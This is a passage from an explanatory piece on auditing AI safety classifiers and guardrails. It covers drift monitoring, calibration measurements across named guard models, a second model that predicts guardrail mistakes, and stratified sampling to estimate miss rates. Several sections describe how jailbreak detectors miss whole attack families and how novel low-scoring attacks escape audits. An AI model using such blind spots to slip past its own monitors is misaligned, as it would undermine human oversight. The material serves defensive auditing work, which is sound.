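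The flag rate is the easiest signal to monitor because the system already records every flag. In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests were harmful. If the classifier went from catching 95% of those to catching 50%, the number of flags would drop from about 1,095 to 1,050. That number varies by about 33 in either direction by chance, so the auditor would probably not notice the drop.

A change in the kind of user can have a much larger effect. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. One detector then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. An auditor might mistake such a jump for a wave of attacks.

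Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought that detector's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But with Llama 2, the average share of attacks it caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. So a steady flag rate is poor evidence that a classifier still works.

None of these signals can detect a change in policy alone. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that a statistic calculated only from the inputs can't change unless the inputs do. If a company bans advice on picking locks and users keep asking the same questions, every signal stays flat, even though the classifier now misses every request for that advice.

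Label-free monitors can fail even when the inputs change. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), none of those tested gave a reliable warning when a mental health classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. One monitor tracked 22 features and raised scattered alerts before the drift began. If 22 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 68%.

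An auditor can limit false alarms by first running the monitor on a period without drift. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this for safety classifiers, replaying such a period 4,000 times to set the alarm level. It accepts a 30% chance of a false alarm over 19,000 texts. In its simulated drift, new texts grow to up to 30% of traffic. Success in that simulation would be weak evidence that the monitor can detect attacks that make up one text in 10,000.

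### Can an auditor trust the scores as probabilities?

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are harmful. An auditor could then add up the scores of all allowed texts to estimate how many harmful ones the classifier missed. For example, 10,000 allowed texts with a score of 0.02 each would contain about 200 harmful ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

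$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose that, of 100 predictions, 80 have an average confidence of 0.95 and 68 of them are right (85%), while the other 20 have an average confidence of 0.65 and 14 of them are right (70%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size, which is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, or 9%.

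Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that most of the nine guardrails they tested were overconfident. The best average ECE was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. Lek and colleagues published newer measurements in September 2026, using seven datasets they had not trained their own guardrail on. The table also gives log loss, which is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability assigned to the correct label:

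| Guardrail | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on one dataset | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9%, 16.0% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5%, 26.6% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1%, 23.8% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 2.5%, 29.5% | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4%, 27.1% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2%, 26.9% | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard, which has the best averages, is the researchers' own model. The range within each row matters more to an auditor than the differences between the averages, because the same guardrail can be well calibrated on one dataset and off by more than 20 points on another. A company's published ECE may therefore not apply to its traffic.

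Llama Guard 4's log loss was worse than the 0.69 that a classifier would get by giving every text a score of 0.5. A few extremely confident mistakes can push log loss this high. Log loss is an average over texts, and a single text whose correct label gets a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the sum being averaged.

Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ that they fit on labelled data. With $T=2$, a logit of 4 becomes 2 and the score falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The ranking of texts and every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. Contextual calibration, as *UniGuard* (2026) describes it, doesn't require labelled data. It measures how the guardrail scores an empty input such as "N/A" and corrects other scores for that bias. Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration worked well for prompts and that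 temperature scaling was better for responses.

Some guardrails produce scores that can barely be adjusted. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) studied guardrails for images and text. For a guardrail that gives only a label, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. But a guardrail that reasons before giving a label put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when its false positive rate was held to 1%.

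A classifier calibrated on a benchmark can be miscalibrated on ordinary traffic, where harmful texts are much rarer. If new attacks get very low scores, an auditor who estimates the number of harmful texts by adding up the scores will count almost none of these attacks, so the estimate is least reliable when the classifier is getting worse.

### Predicting a guardrail's mistakes

Privacy rules sometimes prevent people from reading any traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a separate model could find a guardrail's mistakes in that case. This second model receives a text and the guardrail's decision and predicts whether the decision is correct. It doesn't need the guardrail's scores or weights.

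The three researchers, who work at Microsoft, used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation on 13 public datasets. Their baseline assumes that the guardrail is always right, so its accuracy equals the guardrail's own. The best results came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, with instructions and ten labelled examples. They also fine-tuned smaller language models and trained small networks on embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. These are the shares of guardrail decisions that each method judged correctly:

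| Guardrail | Assume it is right | GPT-5.4, best version | Best fine-tuned model | Network on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 76.1% | 70.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 76.2% | 70.3% |

GPT-5.4 improved on the baseline by an average of 11 to 26 points, with the largest gain for the weakest guardrail. But for Qwen3Guard, the version in the table beat the baseline on only six of the 13 datasets, and for gpt-oss-safeguard, it missed 38% of the wrong decisions.

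There are only two labels, so predicting whether a guardrail's decision is correct amounts to predicting the label. GPT-5.4 may just be a better guardrail than the three it was checking, without being able to predict their particular weaknesses. To test this, the researchers could have GPT-5.4 label each text without seeing the guardrail's decision, then count every disagreement as a predicted mistake. Their main results compare GPT-5.4's predictions only with assuming that the guardrail is always right.

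The baseline would also be much harder to beat in ordinary traffic, where the guardrail is rarely wrong and the checker's false alarms could far outnumber the mistakes it finds.

Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the predictions to rank decisions, not to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. Of the models that gave probabilities, which excludes GPT-5.4, the best-calibrated still had an expected calibration error of about 21%. Ranking worked better. The three guardrails were wrong in 33% to 44% of all decisions, but a company could accept the 37.5% to 52.0% of decisions that the best model for each guardrail ranked as most reliable, with an error rate of 15%, and send the rest to a stronger checker.

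For companies that don't allow even a model to read the text, the researchers replaced each embedding with a noisy string of 3,072 bits. At an error rate of 10%, this version could keep 14.4% of gpt-oss-safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the decisions of the other guardrails.

### Sampling by score

If people can read some of the traffic, a stratified audit gives a direct estimate of the miss rate. The auditor divides the texts into groups, or strata, by score and labels a random sample from each. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ texts and the auditor finds $m_h$ harmful ones in a sample of $n_h$, the estimated total is

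$$\hat M=\sum_h N_h\,\hat p_h,\qquad \hat p_h=\frac{m_h}{n_h}$$

This weighting corrects for reading a larger share of some strata than others. The approximate standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_h N_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores a million texts and the auditor can afford 2,000 labels:

| Score | Texts | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful |
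|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more (flagged) | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 4,000 | 400 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 100 |
| Below 0.01 | 974,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier caught an estimated 1,000 harmful texts and missed an estimated 300, so its estimated false negative rate is 300/1,300, or 23%. The standard error of the estimated misses is 60, which gives a 95% interval of about 180 to 420 for the misses and about 16% to 30% for the false negative rate. If the auditor had instead drawn 1,800 allowed texts at random, the sample would have contained about 0.5 missed harmful texts on average.

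The method works best when the misses lie just below the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues found such a case with Llama 2, where one detector caught 11% of a family of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them when that rate was 7.6%. An auditor who sampled heavily just below the threshold would have found these misses quickly.

But the interval in the example is much too narrow, because the formula treats a stratum with no harmful texts in the sample as if it certainly contained none. If none of 400 labeled texts is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 0.75%, or 7,300 of the 974,000 texts. If the true number were that high, the false negative rate would be 88%.

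Suppose 500 texts from a new kind of attack all score below 0.01. The classifier has then missed 800 harmful texts in total, and the true false negative rate is 44%. The sample of 400 has an 81% chance of containing none of the 500, in which case the auditor still reports 23%. If the sample includes one, that text counts as 2,435, and the estimate rises to 73%. To show with 95% confidence that the stratum contains fewer than 500 harmful texts, the auditor would have to read about 5,800 texts from it and find none that are harmful.

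Harmful texts do sometimes get such low scores. In the same study, another detector, which the researchers had adapted, scored attacks from one family lower than harmless prompts in 91% of pairs with Llama 3.

A second detector that works differently can make these misses easier to find. It could be another company's guardrail, a model like CorrectGuard's or a monitor that tests what prompts do. Suppose it flags 4,000 of the 974,000 low-scoring texts, including 400 of the 500 new attacks. If the auditor makes those 4,000 a separate stratum and labels 400 of them, the sample will contain about 40 attacks, which is enough for a good estimate. The other 100 attacks remain among the 970,000 texts that neither detector flags.

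Auditors will probably also need several rounds to confirm a decline. If the estimate rises from 23% to 30% next month, each with a margin of about 7 points, the rise could be chance, because the margin on the difference is about 10 points. Each further check also adds another chance of a false alarm. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) addresses this with an upper bound on the current error rate that stays valid however often someone checks it. The bound comes from a small random sample of labels, which may arrive late, and signals that need no labels help the system decide how to respond.
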